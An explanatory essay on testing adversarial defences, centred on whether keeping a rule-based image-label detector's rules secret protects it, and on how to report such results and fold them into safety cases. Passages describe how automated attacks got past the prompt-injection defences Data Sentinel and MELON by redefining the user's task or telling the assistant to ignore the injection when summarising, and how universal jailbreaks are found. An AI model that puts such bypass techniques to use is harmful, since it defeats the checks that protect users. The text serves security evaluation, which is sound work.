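The strictest tests of the rule-based detector give the attacker the developers' list of rules, which an outsider would start without. Melacci and colleagues left open the challenge of building a black-box attack that infers the rules and uses them to get past the detector. If such an attack is easy to build, users get the level of protection shown in the rule-aware results, but if it is very hard, they get something closer to the much better black-box results.

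### What is secret

Most of the individual rules, such as "every cat is an animal", are common knowledge, but an outsider does not know which rules the developers chose, how much weight each one has, or where they set the threshold τ. The supporting labels may also be secret, because a system can compute labels such as "hair" and "long neck" while showing users only the main label.

The weights and the threshold matter least. If no penalty exceeds a small number δ, then

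φ ≤ δ × (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ)

On ANIMALS the weights add up to about 27, so an attacker who keeps every penalty at or below 0.001 keeps the constraint loss at or below 0.027. The average loss for ordinary test images was 0.09 with the rule-trained classifier, so the detector would probably accept the attacker's image. The attacker does not need to know the detector's threshold, although knowing it would let them stop earlier and make a smaller change.

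Keeping the choice of rules secret also adds little protection, because labels that obey every true rule about the subject will obey whichever ones the developers picked. An attacker who wants an albatross to pass for an ostrich can copy the full set of labels from a photograph of a real ostrich and aim for all of them. This may take a larger perturbation than satisfying only the developers' rules, since more labels have to change.

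Hidden supporting labels are harder to trigger, because an attacker cannot aim for "long legs" without knowing that the system has that label. The attacker can instead make the image's representation inside a surrogate model resemble that of a real ostrich, in the hope that the system will then assign the hidden labels too. Zimmermann and colleagues broke a different detector with this kind of attack. Melacci and colleagues did not test their own detector against it.

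### Why the rules are not a key

A 128-bit cryptographic key is one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely numbers, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. A list of rules can look just as hard to guess. Suppose that a developer has 33 labels, as in ANIMALS, and writes 16 rules that each involve two or three of them. Any label in a rule can be present or absent, so the number of possible rules is

(528 × 4) + (5,456 × 8) = 45,760

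where 528 and 5,456 are the numbers of pairs and triples of labels. There are about 2²⁰³ ways to choose 16 rules from these, far more than there are 128-bit keys.

Most of the 45,760 candidates are plainly false, and an attacker can rule them out one at a time. The attacker can then obey all the true ones at once, without searching through the lists or finding out which 16 the developer chose.

The developers could not recover from a leak by switching to a different selection of true rules, because an attack that obeys every true rule would still work. False rules would make the detector reject more legitimate images. New supporting labels would give the attacker something new to learn, but the developers would have to label more images and retrain the classifier.

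Even a secret that behaves like a key protects only against attacks that need it. Data Sentinel, one of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, asks a checking model to repeat a secret string and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the model does not repeat the string, the text has presumably taken control of it, and the defence flags the text. A developer could change the string for every input, but the attack did not need to know it. The attack used text that redefined the user's task instead of replacing it, so the checking model still repeated the string and the defence did not flag the text. The system then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

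### Learning the rules from similar data

An outsider who cannot see the rules may still have data that fit them. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned rules automatically from two datasets. One contained records of harmless and hostile network connections, and the other described 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing.

Their method comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every rule of a given form and deletes each one that a genuine record contradicts. For example, TCP and UDP are internet protocols, and SSH and DNS are services that run over them. The method deletes the rule "No UDP connection carries DNS" at the first genuine record of DNS over UDP, but keeps "No UDP connection carries SSH" because no genuine record contradicts it.

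Any mistakes this method makes tend to favour an attacker. Accurate data never contradict a true rule, so the final list keeps every true rule that was among the candidates, along with some that hold only by chance in that sample. An attacker who also obeys the chance rules has less freedom but still passes the check.

The method found 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the web pages. To see how many were accidental, Sheatsley and colleagues also learned rules from the training records alone and applied them to new records. The rules wrongly excluded only 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the web pages. Some of the network rules were ones that experts would write by hand, such as that a refused connection carries no data.

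Learning the rules took three minutes for the network data and seven seconds for the web pages. Sorting continuous measurements into ranges beforehand can take days, but labels that are either present or absent do not need this step. At the speed Sheatsley and colleagues measured, testing the 45,760 candidate rules on as many labelled images as the ANIMALS training set contains (5,808) would take about half a minute. The number of candidates grows quickly with rule length, so an attacker could not test very long rules this way.

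An attacker's main difficulty would be getting the labels. The network and phishing rules concern features of the input, which anyone with similar data can see. The image detector's rules concern labels, so the attacker would need images that somebody had given the same supporting labels. A single photograph labelled "cat" but not "animal" would lead the attacker to discard a true rule, unless they kept any rule that, say, 99% of the images obey.

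Melacci and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were working on neural networks that extract rules of this kind. A tool that saves the defender from writing rules by hand would also save an attacker that work.

### Whether the learned rules stop an attacker

An attacker who has learned the rules must still obey them while fooling the model. Evidence on the difficulty of doing both seems contradictory at first.

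In the 2021 study, up to 82% of the examples from a standard gradient-based attack broke the learned rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair those examples by changing a few more features. On the phishing data, they could not repair about 40% of them, and some of the repaired examples no longer fooled the model. Enforcing the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

A year earlier, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) had concluded in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* that such rules do not appear to make a system robust. Their attacks on two network-intrusion datasets succeeded more than 95% of the time, even while obeying the rules they had learned. In one run, the attack changed about four features on average. When the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features, the attack succeeded about half the time.

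The 2020 study's rules mainly stated which features can occur with which network protocol. The researchers used their own knowledge of networks to choose the protocol as the starting point. The 2021 study's method produced thousands of rules about combinations of features, which leave an attacker fewer options.

The attacks also differed. The 2020 attack checked the rules at every step, while the standard attack in 2021 ignored them until the repair. The 2021 study also tried an attack that changes one feature at a time to make its examples easier to repair. At ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and the researchers could repair almost all of them.

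The 34% therefore measures how much the rules help against an attack that was not built around them. It may overstate that help, because the researchers counted every failed repair as a correct answer by the model. Neither study tests a complete outsider, since the attackers in both had access to a model's parameters when they built their examples. However, the 2020 examples often worked against models trained on other parts of the data, in up to 93% of cases for the main attack, so an attacker with a good surrogate model might not need the target's parameters.

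### Taking the rules from public sources

An attacker can also look up the rules. Mahmood and Elhamifar built their rules from WordNet, which records, for example, that a car is a kind of vehicle. They added broader categories from WordNet to the labels of two image collections, expanding PASCAL-VOC from 20 labels to 35 and NUS-WIDE from 80 to 116.

The consistency check requires a broader label to be present exactly when at least one narrower label under it is present. To remove the label "car" without causing a contradiction, the attack must also remove "vehicle", unless another label under "vehicle" is present. A short program follows these links up and down the hierarchy and lists all the labels that have to change. The attack then searches for an altered image that changes those labels and leaves the rest unchanged.

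The next table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the check caught when the attacker wanted to remove one label and could change each pixel by 0.004. These results are for a classifier that explicitly learns how labels are related.

| What the attack tries to do | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chosen label | 71.9 | 95.2 |
| Remove it and keep all other labels fixed | 94.9 | 84.2 |
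| Remove it and the related labels | 45.0 | 84.3 |
| Remove it and the related labels, and keep the rest fixed | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attack in the last row succeeded on 100% of the PASCAL-VOC images and 99.6% of the NUS-WIDE images. The attack in the third row changed the intended labels near the target but often disturbed others elsewhere, and the check caught many of the resulting contradictions. An attacker who knows only some of the rules might fail in the same way.

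The approach also works with far more labels. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar applied an improved version to a collection with 9,600 labels, using the hierarchy its publishers provide. On the two smaller collections, where they allowed changes of 0.01 per pixel, the share of attacks that both succeeded and kept the labels consistent rose from 75.5% for the simplest attack to 99.4% on PASCAL-VOC, and from 43.5% to 95.8% on NUS-WIDE.

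The simplest attack, which uses no rules, did much better here than in the earlier study, which allowed smaller changes to the image. On PASCAL-VOC, 75.5% of its attempts succeeded with consistent labels, up from 28.1%. Other differences between the studies may have contributed, but an attacker allowed to change the image enough may satisfy the rules without knowing them, as APGD-CE sometimes did against the rule-based detector.

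Unlike an outsider, these attackers could see the classifier's parameters and used exactly the same hierarchy as the check. In the later study, altered images made for one classifier often fooled others too, and those from the rule-following attack did so most often. But for that test the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and a viewer could probably notice changes of that size.

Public sources would not contain every rule in the ANIMALS list. WordNet records that an albatross is a bird, but no general reference work would state that a bird that flies well is an albatross. That rule holds only because the system's other two birds are the ostrich and the penguin. But the system shows its users the seven main labels, and anyone who has seen them could work out the rule.

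In the experiments by Melacci and colleagues, an outsider could have found most of the rules in published sources. The ANIMALS rules come from a published benchmark, and the broader classes of CIFAR-100 come with the dataset. If a company wrote rules for its own products, fewer of them might be public.

### Learning from the system's answers

An attacker who can send queries can also learn from the replies. If the system labels one image "albatross" and rejects a slightly altered version, the attacker learns that the alteration caused a contradiction, but not which one. By trying images between the two, the attacker can find where the rejections begin.

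If the system lists all the labels of every image it accepts, an attacker can apply Valiant's method to the lists. For each accepted image, the attacker deletes the candidate rules that its labels clearly break, since the system would probably have rejected an image that badly broke a real rule. If the system shows only the main label, the attacker learns much less from each answer.

An attacker who relies only on answers of "accepted" or "rejected" learns at most one bit per query, so a rough minimum for identifying one list among 2²⁰³ is 203 queries. If the system rejects only one image in ten, each answer carries about 0.47 bits on average and the minimum rises to about 430. The real number could be far higher because many answers would repeat what the attacker already knows, but an attacker does not need the exact list.

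The attacker may not need a list of the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues describe the common practice of training a surrogate model on the target's answers. An attacker could train such a model to predict rejections as well as labels, and then attack its version of the detector. Melacci and colleagues' black-box attacker trained a surrogate of the classifier but did not try to imitate the detector.

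In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues studied attackers who see only the final label and do not know whether the system has a defence. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to adjust the settings of two existing attacks according to the system's answers. The defences checked for queries that resembled earlier ones, because attacks that proceed in small steps typically send such queries. The table shows success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

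| Defence | BAGS, standard settings | BAGS, tuned | HSJA, standard settings | HSJA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed | 0 | 93 | 7 | 85 |
| Blacklight, an earlier defence | 0 | 98 | 15 | 78 |
| Tuned against the attack | 0 | 30 | 0 | 2 |

The fixed defence looked almost perfect against attackers who kept their standard settings, but it failed against those who adjusted them. None of these attackers had been told how the defence worked. They only needed to find out which settings got through, which they could do without reconstructing the defence.

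The defence in the last row had learned from attacks, and it did much better. When the attacker and the defender both kept learning, the attacker's best results were 5% with BAGS and 23% with HSJA. The rule-based detector is a fixed defence, because its rules and threshold stay the same however many suspicious queries arrive.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also point out that an open rejection helps the attacker. When their own defence detects a possible attack, it returns the second most likely label instead of rejecting the input, so the attacker cannot be sure that the defence has acted. But a legitimate user whose image triggers the defence gets a wrong answer instead of a refusal. This happened rarely in their tests, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

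These success rates do not apply directly to the rule-based detector. An attack counted as successful if it changed the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 3, which is 100 times the limit of 0.03 that Melacci and colleagues used on CIFAR-100 images of the same size. Even without a defence, HSJA's average change after 5,000 queries was about 0.4. An attacker limited to 0.03 would therefore probably have to use queries to improve a surrogate and then use the surrogate's gradients to find the altered image. The 5,000 queries also exclude those the attacker used to learn the settings.

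### What secrecy is worth

The value of keeping a design secret is the difference in success rate between an attacker who knows the design and one who has the same access to the system but doesn't know it. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the prompt-injection defence MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with it.

MELON runs an assistant twice. In the first run, the assistant carries out the user's request, and MELON records each action it takes with a tool, such as sending an email. In the second run, MELON replaces the request with a harmless one, summarising what the tools returned. If the assistant repeats a recorded action, the instruction probably came from the tool output and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection.

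The uninformed search did so well against MELON because it happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. With full knowledge of the design, the search soon found injections that told the assistant to ignore them if it was only summarising. Keeping the design secret therefore stopped about 19 attacks in every 100, and the design itself stopped at most 5. Most of this protection would disappear once the design became known, and MELON's inventors had published it. Black-box attacks have also got past commercial filters whose makers keep the details private.

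For the rule-based detector, the closest comparison is between two attackers who both have the trained model, but only one knows the rules. Against the fine-tuned full defence, the best attack without the rules reduced accuracy to 66.6% on ANIMALS and 37.8% on CIFAR-100, while the rule-aware attack reduced it to 60.7% and 37.6%. By this measure, hiding the rules preserved 5.9 percentage points of accuracy on ANIMALS and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. The true benefit may be larger, because the rule-aware attack used a weaker search method, and a better one might have exploited the rules more effectively.

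Hiding the model protected the fine-tuned version more than hiding the rules did. When attackers had only a surrogate and no rules, their best attack left 82.2% accuracy on ANIMALS, 15.6 points more than when they had the model itself. For the lighter version on ANIMALS, hiding the model raised accuracy under the best attack without the rules by 8.2 points, from 47.8% to 56.0%. Hiding the rules gave no measurable benefit there, because the rule-aware attack left 56.8% accuracy, making it weaker than the best attack without the rules.

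### An experiment that would settle it

These studies answer only part of the question from 2022. They show that a computer can learn rules of this general kind from data in minutes, that public sources supply enough rules for label-consistent attacks, and that attackers can adjust to a defence they have never seen. But the attackers who used rules could also see inside a model, and those who had only the system's answers faced defences without rules. An outsider could probably work out enough of the rules when the system shows all its labels. When the system hides the supporting labels, the evidence does not support a confident answer either way.

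An experiment could settle this by testing one trained detector against attackers who differ only in what they know about it. Each attacker in the table also has everything that the attackers in the rows above have.

| Attacker | Additional knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unaware | None |
| Knows the design | The detector looks for contradictory labels |
| Uses public knowledge | Rules written from the visible labels and reference works |
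| Learns from data | Rules learned from a separate set of labelled images |
| Learns from answers | Corrections to those rules, based on the system's replies |
| Has the list | The developers' actual rules |
| Has everything | The weights and the threshold |

All seven attackers should have the same surrogate and the same search method, which should be at least as strong as APGD-CE. Each should also be allowed to use any attack available to an attacker higher in the table, so that extra knowledge can never make an attacker's result worse. A second round, in which all seven have the trained model, would separate the value of hiding the rules from the value of hiding the model.

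For each attacker, the researchers would plot success against the number of queries, with a matching curve for the undefended classifier. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries per image are a reasonable start, along with a test that allows no queries and one that allows many more. The count should include the queries that the attacker spends on learning the rules. If learning takes Q queries, and the attacker then sends q queries for each of n images and succeeds on a share s of them, the cost of each success is

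(Q + n × q) / (n × s)

Suppose an attacker needs 5,000 queries to work out the rules (Q) and then 50 for each image (q), and half the disguised images succeed (s). Each success takes an average of 1,100 queries if the attacker has 10 images to disguise, but only 110 if there are 1,000. Keeping the rules secret would then seriously hinder an attacker with a few images but barely hinder one with many.

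The researchers should also vary what the system reveals. One version would show all its labels and report each rejection, another would show only the main label, and a third could return a different label instead of a rejection. For the attackers who write their own rules, several people should each produce a list, since one person's might be unusually good or bad.

Melacci and colleagues' shortened lists of ANIMALS rules would also suit a test of partial knowledge. Giving the attacker a shortened list while the detector keeps the full one would show how many rules an outsider has to find. A second test could have the detector use a random half of the rules while the attacker obeys them all, to show whether the developers' selection gives any protection.

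With the 1,243 images in the ANIMALS test set, differences of more than about four points between attackers would be clear.

The most important comparison is between an attacker who learns from the detector's answers and one who has the list of rules. If the first attacker comes to succeed as often as the second within a few thousand queries, secrecy only delays the attacker, and the detector's strength should be judged by its result against the attacker who has the list. If a large gap remains even after many more queries, the hidden rules do protect the system, as long as nobody leaks them.

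## Writing the result down

Many readers see only a sentence or two of a test result. If those sentences leave out who the attacker was or how the system performs without the defence, even careful measurements will mislead them.

### Nine things to report

1. What the attacker knew and could access. Without this, readers cannot tell a defence that survived expert study from one that its attackers had never heard of. Carlini and colleagues add that a claim with no stated threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.
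2. The strongest attack tried, and the effort behind it. Accuracy after 50 steps and accuracy after 5,000 look the same in a table. Readers need the attack's settings and the time people spent adapting it.
3. The undefended baseline. An accuracy of 60% under attack may be a large gain or no gain.
4. The benefit at several budgets. With only one budget, the authors may have picked the point where the defence looks best, perhaps without meaning to.
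5. Informed and unaware attackers in separate columns. In a merged figure, success against unaware attackers hides failure against informed ones.
6. False rejections. A detector that rejects everything is never fooled.
7. Uncertainty. Otherwise readers will treat a two-point difference on a few hundred images as real.
8. What the developers kept secret, and what happens if it leaks. If a report omits this, an operator may publish the secret in a user manual, or have no plan for the day it gets out.
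9. The date. An undated figure keeps circulating after better attacks have overtaken it.

Publishing the code and the trained model lets other people check most of these items. Carlini and colleagues note that when Athalye's team tested the 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them.

### The list filled in

The next table applies the list to the rule-based detector on ANIMALS, using the fine-tuned classifier and a maximum change of 0.5. The last column shows what Melacci and colleagues did not supply.

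| Item | What the paper supplies | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and access | Informed attackers have the model and the rules. Unaware ones have a surrogate and no rules | An attacker with the rules but only a surrogate |
| Strongest attack and effort | Informed: the rule-aware attack, 50 steps. Unaware: APGD-CE, five restarts | Computing time, hours of work, the worst result for each image |
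| Undefended baseline | 12.9% accuracy with the model exposed, 47.2% with it hidden | – |
| Benefit by budget | Curves for the researchers' own attack, up to a change of 1 | Curves for the other four attacks |
| Separate columns | 60.7% informed, 82.2% unaware | – |
| False rejections | Threshold set to reject 10% of validation images. Clean accuracy falls from 98.6% to 93.2% | How many attacked images the system rejected and how many it labelled correctly |
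| Uncertainty | Averages over repeated runs | Error bars on accuracy under attack |
| Secrets | Results with the rules exposed | How hard the rules are to work out, and a plan for a leak |
| Date | Final manuscript of 29 December 2021 | When the tests took place |

Readers can partly fill the gap on uncertainty themselves. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

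The researchers ran their own attack on 1,000 images, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.0 points on the defended 60.7% and 2.1 points on the undefended 12.9%. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the 47.8-point gain is about 3.7 points. These margins cover only the choice of images, not differences between training runs or the possibility of a better attack, which is the larger worry. Even for the five attacks the researchers ran, the gain could be anywhere from 11.4 to 60.7 points, because the per-image results are missing.

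The paper is better than many on the items that matter most. It includes a baseline, an attacker who knows how the defence works, and an honest figure for clean images. Most of the missing items would have taken its authors little extra work, since they must have had the per-image results and the rejection counts at some stage.

### Three wordings of one result

An overstated version might read:

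> Domain knowledge makes image classifiers robust. The detector keeps accuracy at 98% under attack, at no additional cost.

The claim "makes image classifiers robust" generalises from the most favourable dataset. On CIFAR-100, the full defence did only about two points better than the same classifier rejecting a tenth of its images at random. The figure "98% under attack" comes from one attack by someone who had neither the rules nor the model. A different attack by the same person lowered the figure to 82.2%, and an informed attacker lowered it to 60.7%. The phrase "at no additional cost" appears in the paper's conclusion, but elsewhere the paper makes the narrower claim of "no additional training cost", which is fair for a classifier that already predicts all the labels. The broader claim leaves out the effect of false rejections on users.

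A dismissive version might read:

> The detector is broken. An attacker who knows the rules can bypass it, so it provides no security.

"Broken" suggests the defended system does no better than an undefended one, yet the informed attacker's success rate fell from 87.1% to 39.3%. "Can bypass it" is true and comes almost directly from the paper, but the original sentence continues "even though at the cost of an increased perturbation size". The shortened version gives neither the attacker's success rate nor the size of the change. "So it provides no security" does not follow from either fact. It would be nearly true of a system where a single accepted forgery does all the damage and the attacker can keep trying, but the sentence would then have to describe that system.

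An accurate version takes more words:

> With the defence in place, an attacker who had the model and the rules, and could change each animal photograph by a Euclidean length of 0.5, got a wrong label accepted for at least 39% of images. Without the defence, the figure was at least 87%. For attackers with neither the model nor the rules, the figures were 18% with the defence and 53% without it. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.6% to 93.2%. On a second dataset, it did little better than rejecting images at random. The tests date from 2021 or earlier and do not show how hard the rules are to work out.

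The opening clause states the attacker's knowledge, access and budget so that readers see these conditions before any number. "At least" is there because a better attack could raise either success rate. "Got a wrong label accepted" makes clear that a rejection counts as a win for the defence, which "accuracy under attack" does not. The second sentence mentions the model as well as the rules because the two groups of attackers differed in both, and a reader might otherwise attribute the whole difference to secrecy. An author would most like to leave out the sentence about the second dataset, but without it a developer whose labels form a simple hierarchy, as in CIFAR-100, would expect a benefit that the tests did not find.

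If there is room for only one sentence, it should be the first.

### Which number goes first

The worst result comes first because attackers choose their attacks. The paper reports ten results for the full defence on ANIMALS, five from attacks with the model exposed and five from attacks through a surrogate. They average 90%, but an attacker able to run all ten would pick the one that leaves 60.7%. An author could also raise the average by adding weak attacks to the table.

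The worst-case figure, measured against attackers who know the defence, also depends on fewer conditions, because only a better attack can lower it. The figure for attackers who don't know the defence can become irrelevant without any change to the defence, if attackers read the paper or someone sells them a tool.

Leading with the worst case can lead readers to reject a useful defence. A spam filter that stops 30% of adaptive attacks and 95% of other attacks may be well worth running, but a manager who sees only "30%" may switch it off. To prevent this, the report can give the 95% figure immediately after the 30% and state which attackers it applies to.

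Averaging the two figures doesn't help, because the result depends on the mix of attacks, which readers can't see. That filter stops 92% of attacks overall if 5% of them are adaptive, but only 69% if 40% are. An author who writes "stops 92% of attacks" is presenting a forecast about attackers as a property of the filter.

A weighted figure is defensible when an operator is deciding about one system and has measured the mix of attacks on it. The harm from each success should also be small and add up, as with spam, so that the average corresponds to a real total. The operator should weight attacks by the harm they do, and publish the weights and both components so that others can substitute their own weights. The operator's logs will probably still undercount adaptive attackers, whose successes are the hardest to notice, so it is safer to show the result for a range of weights.

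### What published guidance asks for

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues gives the most detailed advice on testing, sorted into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. It calls for a precise threat model, adaptive attacks, the attack settings, clean accuracy, a curve of attack success against attack budget and, for defences that reject inputs, a curve showing the effect of the rejection threshold.

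It differs from the nine items in two ways. It recommends attacking a similar undefended model mainly to confirm that the attack works, so an author could follow the advice without reporting a residual benefit. It also has no column for unaware attackers, which an operator needs if most real attackers are unaware.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the checklist mechanically. They call its items neither necessary nor sufficient, since a useless defence could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. The same applies to the nine items here, because a report can fill in every row and still rest on a poor attack.

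*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by NIST, supplies a vocabulary intended as a basis for later standards and practice guides. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An author can use these terms to fill in the first item on the list, but a report could use them all correctly and still omit the baseline.

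The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* address developers who have to decide whether to release a language model. The process has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep them effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, partly through outside testers.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
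5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let third parties criticise the reasoning.

The first step is the main addition to the academic checklist. A success rate of 39% can't be judged good or bad until somebody has stated what rate the system can tolerate, preferably before seeing the result. The institute also accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and suggests publishing redacted versions. For a partial defence, the redacted version should still include the attacker's knowledge, the baseline and the date, because the remaining numbers mean little without them.

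GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report each major configuration separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. It also recommends reporting false rejections of harmless prompts and how well a model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards. Performance after a bypass matters because a successful jailbreak may still leave the model less capable.

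Timm and colleagues put several of these ideas into practice in their leaderboard. They give the week of testing (the week of 13 July 2026), separate random from expert-guided attacks, report 95% intervals, and mark costs as lower bounds where no attack succeeded. They also state that failing the test shows a model lacks protections already in use elsewhere, but that passing it does not show the model is secure.

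### From attacker effort to an estimate of risk

An operator with a complete report may still not know whether to deploy the system. A *safety case* is meant to answer that question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers have begun to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk.

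In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. They consider the danger that a novice with less than $30,000 uses the assistant over weeks or months to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has had answered after each hour of work. The developer does not ban the testers' accounts, since that would interrupt the search, but testers learn when they would have been banned. The developer then adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

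The result is a function E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. If a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, r requests take r / Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

p_post(r / Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r / Q)

Here p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, with safeguards (post) or without them (pre). The yearly risk is

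R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Clymer and colleagues calculate R for a world without the assistant and subtract it from R for the assistant with safeguards. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

This simplified example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success if it lasts long enough and no chance otherwise. An unprotected assistant answers two requests a day for 60 days. Getting past the safeguards for those 120 requests adds 40 days.

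| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 100 | 10% | 0.2 |

The safeguards lengthen the attacker's work by only two thirds, but they cut the added risk from 0.5 successes a year to 0.1. That result depends on how persistent attackers are. If 20% rather than 10% of attempts lasted 100 days, the added risk would triple to 0.3 with the same test results. No test of the safeguards can measure persistence, so the developer has to ask experts to estimate it.

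The model also changes how to interpret some figures for attacker effort. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for some models, up from ten minutes. If a novice could find one as quickly and then reuse it freely, the 60-day project would take about 61 days, and the 42-fold increase would deter almost nobody. But Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has detected. If the novice then needed a new seven-hour search every day, the searches would add some 52 eight-hour days and the project would take about 112 days, so most of the protection in this example comes from the speed of patching.

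Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, among other things, that the number of attempts is fixed, that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, and that people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They accept that some of these assumptions are false and argue that a developer can choose parameter values that err towards overstating the risk. But they warn that the model may raise too many false alarms if every value errs that way.

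The method suits harms that take many requests over a long period. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to apply where a few requests can do significant damage, which would include an image detector guarding a door. Melacci and colleagues report success at a fixed perturbation size but no measure of the attacker's time, so their results could not be used in such a model anyway.

### When a result expires

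The statement that certain attacks left 60.7% accuracy in 2021 will always be true. Its value as an estimate of the detector's present strength can disappear overnight. A report should therefore name the events that would make it out of date:

| Event | Figures affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a stronger attack | Accuracy with and without the defence | Run the attack on both systems |
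| The rules leak | Results for unaware attackers | Rely on the informed figure |
| A cheap tool automates the attack | Costs, and the mix of attackers | Recalculate both |
| The developers change the model, rules or threshold | All of them | Design a new adaptive attack |

Carlini and colleagues want authors to cite the new figure when a stronger attack lowers a defence's accuracy. If a paper claimed 99% and later work reduced it to 80%, the defence's accuracy is 80% and the original result is wrong. Corrections may be slow to arrive, since in 2019 the group counted only one paper that re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

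A cheaper attack tool can make attacks profitable that used to lose money, which can undo the argument for deploying a defence even if every success rate stays the same. Once a tool is on sale, attackers who don't know how the defence works can also get the same results as those who do, so any figure weighted across the two groups needs new weights.

Some test results come to overstate a defence's strength over time. Timm and colleagues expect developers to block widely shared jailbreak prompts, so they adapted the underlying techniques instead of copying the prompts word for word. A developer who keeps re-testing with the same public prompts may see the attack success rate fall because the filter now recognises those prompts, while new versions of the same techniques still work.

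A safety case needs a response time as well as a list of events. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps paying testers after release, lets them buy jailbreaks on black markets as a novice might, and promises to act within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so one month was enough. They assumed that the jailbreak would not lead more people to attempt misuse, but a well-publicised one might. They say a month is too slow where somebody could do serious harm within days.

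For the rule-based detector on ANIMALS, one of these events had happened before the tests began, because Melacci and colleagues trace the rules to a 1986 textbook. The attacks tried so far suggest that an attacker who has the rules but only a surrogate model would leave accuracy between 60.7% and 82.2%. Until someone tests that attacker, an operator should plan for 60.7% accuracy.
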